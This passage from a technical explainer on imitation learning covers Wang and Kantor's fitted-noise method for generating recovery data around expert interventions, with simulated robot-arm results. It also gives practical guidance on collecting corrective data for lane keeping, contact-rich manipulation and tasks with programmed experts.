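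The method mixes the expert's actions with the policy's. Letting the policy run alone and measuring its distance from the recording would be misleading, because the policy may sensibly go around an obstacle on the other side. The policy is a diffusion model, so the method adds noise to the expert's recorded action sequence and lets the policy remove it. The more noise it adds, the more the result resembles the policy's own actions rather than the expert's.

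Let $b$ be the share of noise in the mixture, from 0 to 1. The expert's part pulls the robot back to the recorded path, and the policy's part pulls it towards a path at an unknown distance $W$. If the expert's pull is $\kappa$ times as strong, the two balance at a distance of

$$x=\frac{Wb}{b+\kappa(1-b)}.$$

For example, if $\kappa=4$ and $b=0.5$, the robot settles at $0.2W$. If that measured distance is one typical step of the robot's movement, $W$ is five steps. Wang and Kantor try 13 mixtures, discard those in which the robot diverges from the path, and fit $W$ and $\kappa$ to the rest. They then scale the noise so that its total variance equals the squared distance:

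$$\Sigma=\frac{\|W\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma .$$

Next, software draws states from this distribution around each intervention. A simple controller computes a smooth return from each state to a point slightly further along the recorded path, with accelerations no larger than those in the demonstrations. The training label includes this return path, whereas PARS leaves the network to determine it.

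Wang and Kantor tested the method on a simulated three-jointed arm that has to reach a target between obstacles in a plane. The base policy learned from 500 demonstrations and succeeded 68.0% of the time. All the policies in the table used the same interventions, and the fixed noise levels are measured in typical robot steps.

| Training data added to the demonstrations | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
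|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions only | 79.9% | 81.9% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| With fixed noise, 4 steps | 82.7% | 86.1% | 86.3% | 87.7% | 89.2% |
| With fixed noise, 16 steps | 83.2% | 85.1% | 83.8% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| With fitted noise | 82.0% | 86.2% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

Fitted noise added 2.8 percentage points on average, and two rounds of interventions with fitted noise did about as well as four rounds without it. Fixed noise of four steps worked equally well, so the advantage of fitting is that it avoids a search for the right noise level.

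Too much noise was harmful in later rounds. The best noise level was between 8 and 16 steps in the first round and between 2 and 4 by the fourth, presumably because a better policy strays less. The return controller, as described, also doesn't check for obstacles, so large displacements in a narrow space may have produced labels that lead to a collision.

A second test used camera images of a simulated robot arm reaching for an engine lever. Interventions alone left success at about 58%, the same as the base policy. Fitted noise raised it to 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, but the standard errors were 4 to 5 points, so these gains are uncertain. The altered examples kept the original images, so their joint readings no longer matched the images.

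Both tests were run in simulation, with a path planner that had full knowledge of the obstacles as the expert. The planner took over when the policy was about to collide or had stalled, and then handed control back. If a human expert hesitated for a second during an intervention, expanding the recording would produce many examples of hesitation, just as ALVINN's shifted images multiplied the driver's mistakes. Wang and Kantor leave tests with human experts to future work.

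### Lane keeping

When a car is slightly off center, its sideways position and heading matter most. Engineers can compute a good label from these two quantities, and real cameras can supply much of the image. A team that hasn't started recording should probably install side cameras, as in DAVE-2, and use software only for small shifts and rotations.

Side cameras alone may not be enough. Codevilla and colleagues' networks all used them, but those trained without noisy driving did much worse. A simulator or closed track is a reasonable place to add steering disturbances.

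Once a policy is good enough for supervised road tests, a safety driver has to watch it anyway, so the driver's takeovers provide corrective data with little extra effort, though engineers still have to remove late or unnecessary ones. Takeovers are also more useful than shifted images for errors that geometry can't correct, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian.

### Contact-rich manipulation

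When a robot inserts a peg or pulls on cloth, a small error can change what happens next, and the right response is hard to compute. Human corrections have the best direct evidence for such tasks. In Ai and colleagues' peg task, corrections raised success from 28% to 92%, while extra demonstrations raised it to 48%. With 25 trials per policy, the exact rates are somewhat uncertain, but there is little doubt that corrections did better.

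A sensible plan is to collect enough demonstrations for the robot to reach the difficult stage, then spend most of the remaining human time correcting its mistakes there. One batch of corrections may be enough. If the policy still fails, a second batch will show whether it is making the same mistakes.

Synthetic data is still useful for parts of the task. Adding noise around the recorded path can teach an arm to recover while it moves through free space. If the objects are rigid and a simulator can reproduce the contact, software can also generate many recoveries from a few human ones, as IntervenGen does. This is riskier for a shirt or a cardboard box because of errors in the simulated physics. Any method that lets a half-trained policy touch fragile objects can break them, so early corrections need replaceable objects or a person who can stop the robot in time.

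### A task with a cheap programmed expert

If a program can supply labels, expert time is no longer the main constraint. In a simulator, rollouts take little effort and failures do no damage, so DAgger is the natural choice. Querying nearby synthetic states can further reduce the number of rollouts if the program can label them quickly.

On a physical machine, rollouts take time and crashes cost money. Noise injection is a safer way to start, because the expert stays in control. Once the policy is competent, it can take over more of the actions and reveal mistakes that random disturbances miss, as happened on the off-road track.

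After each round, engineers can also measure the learner's error on the states it visited, as Pan and colleagues did. If that error stops falling, they should check whether the expert is using information the learner lacks before running another round of queries.
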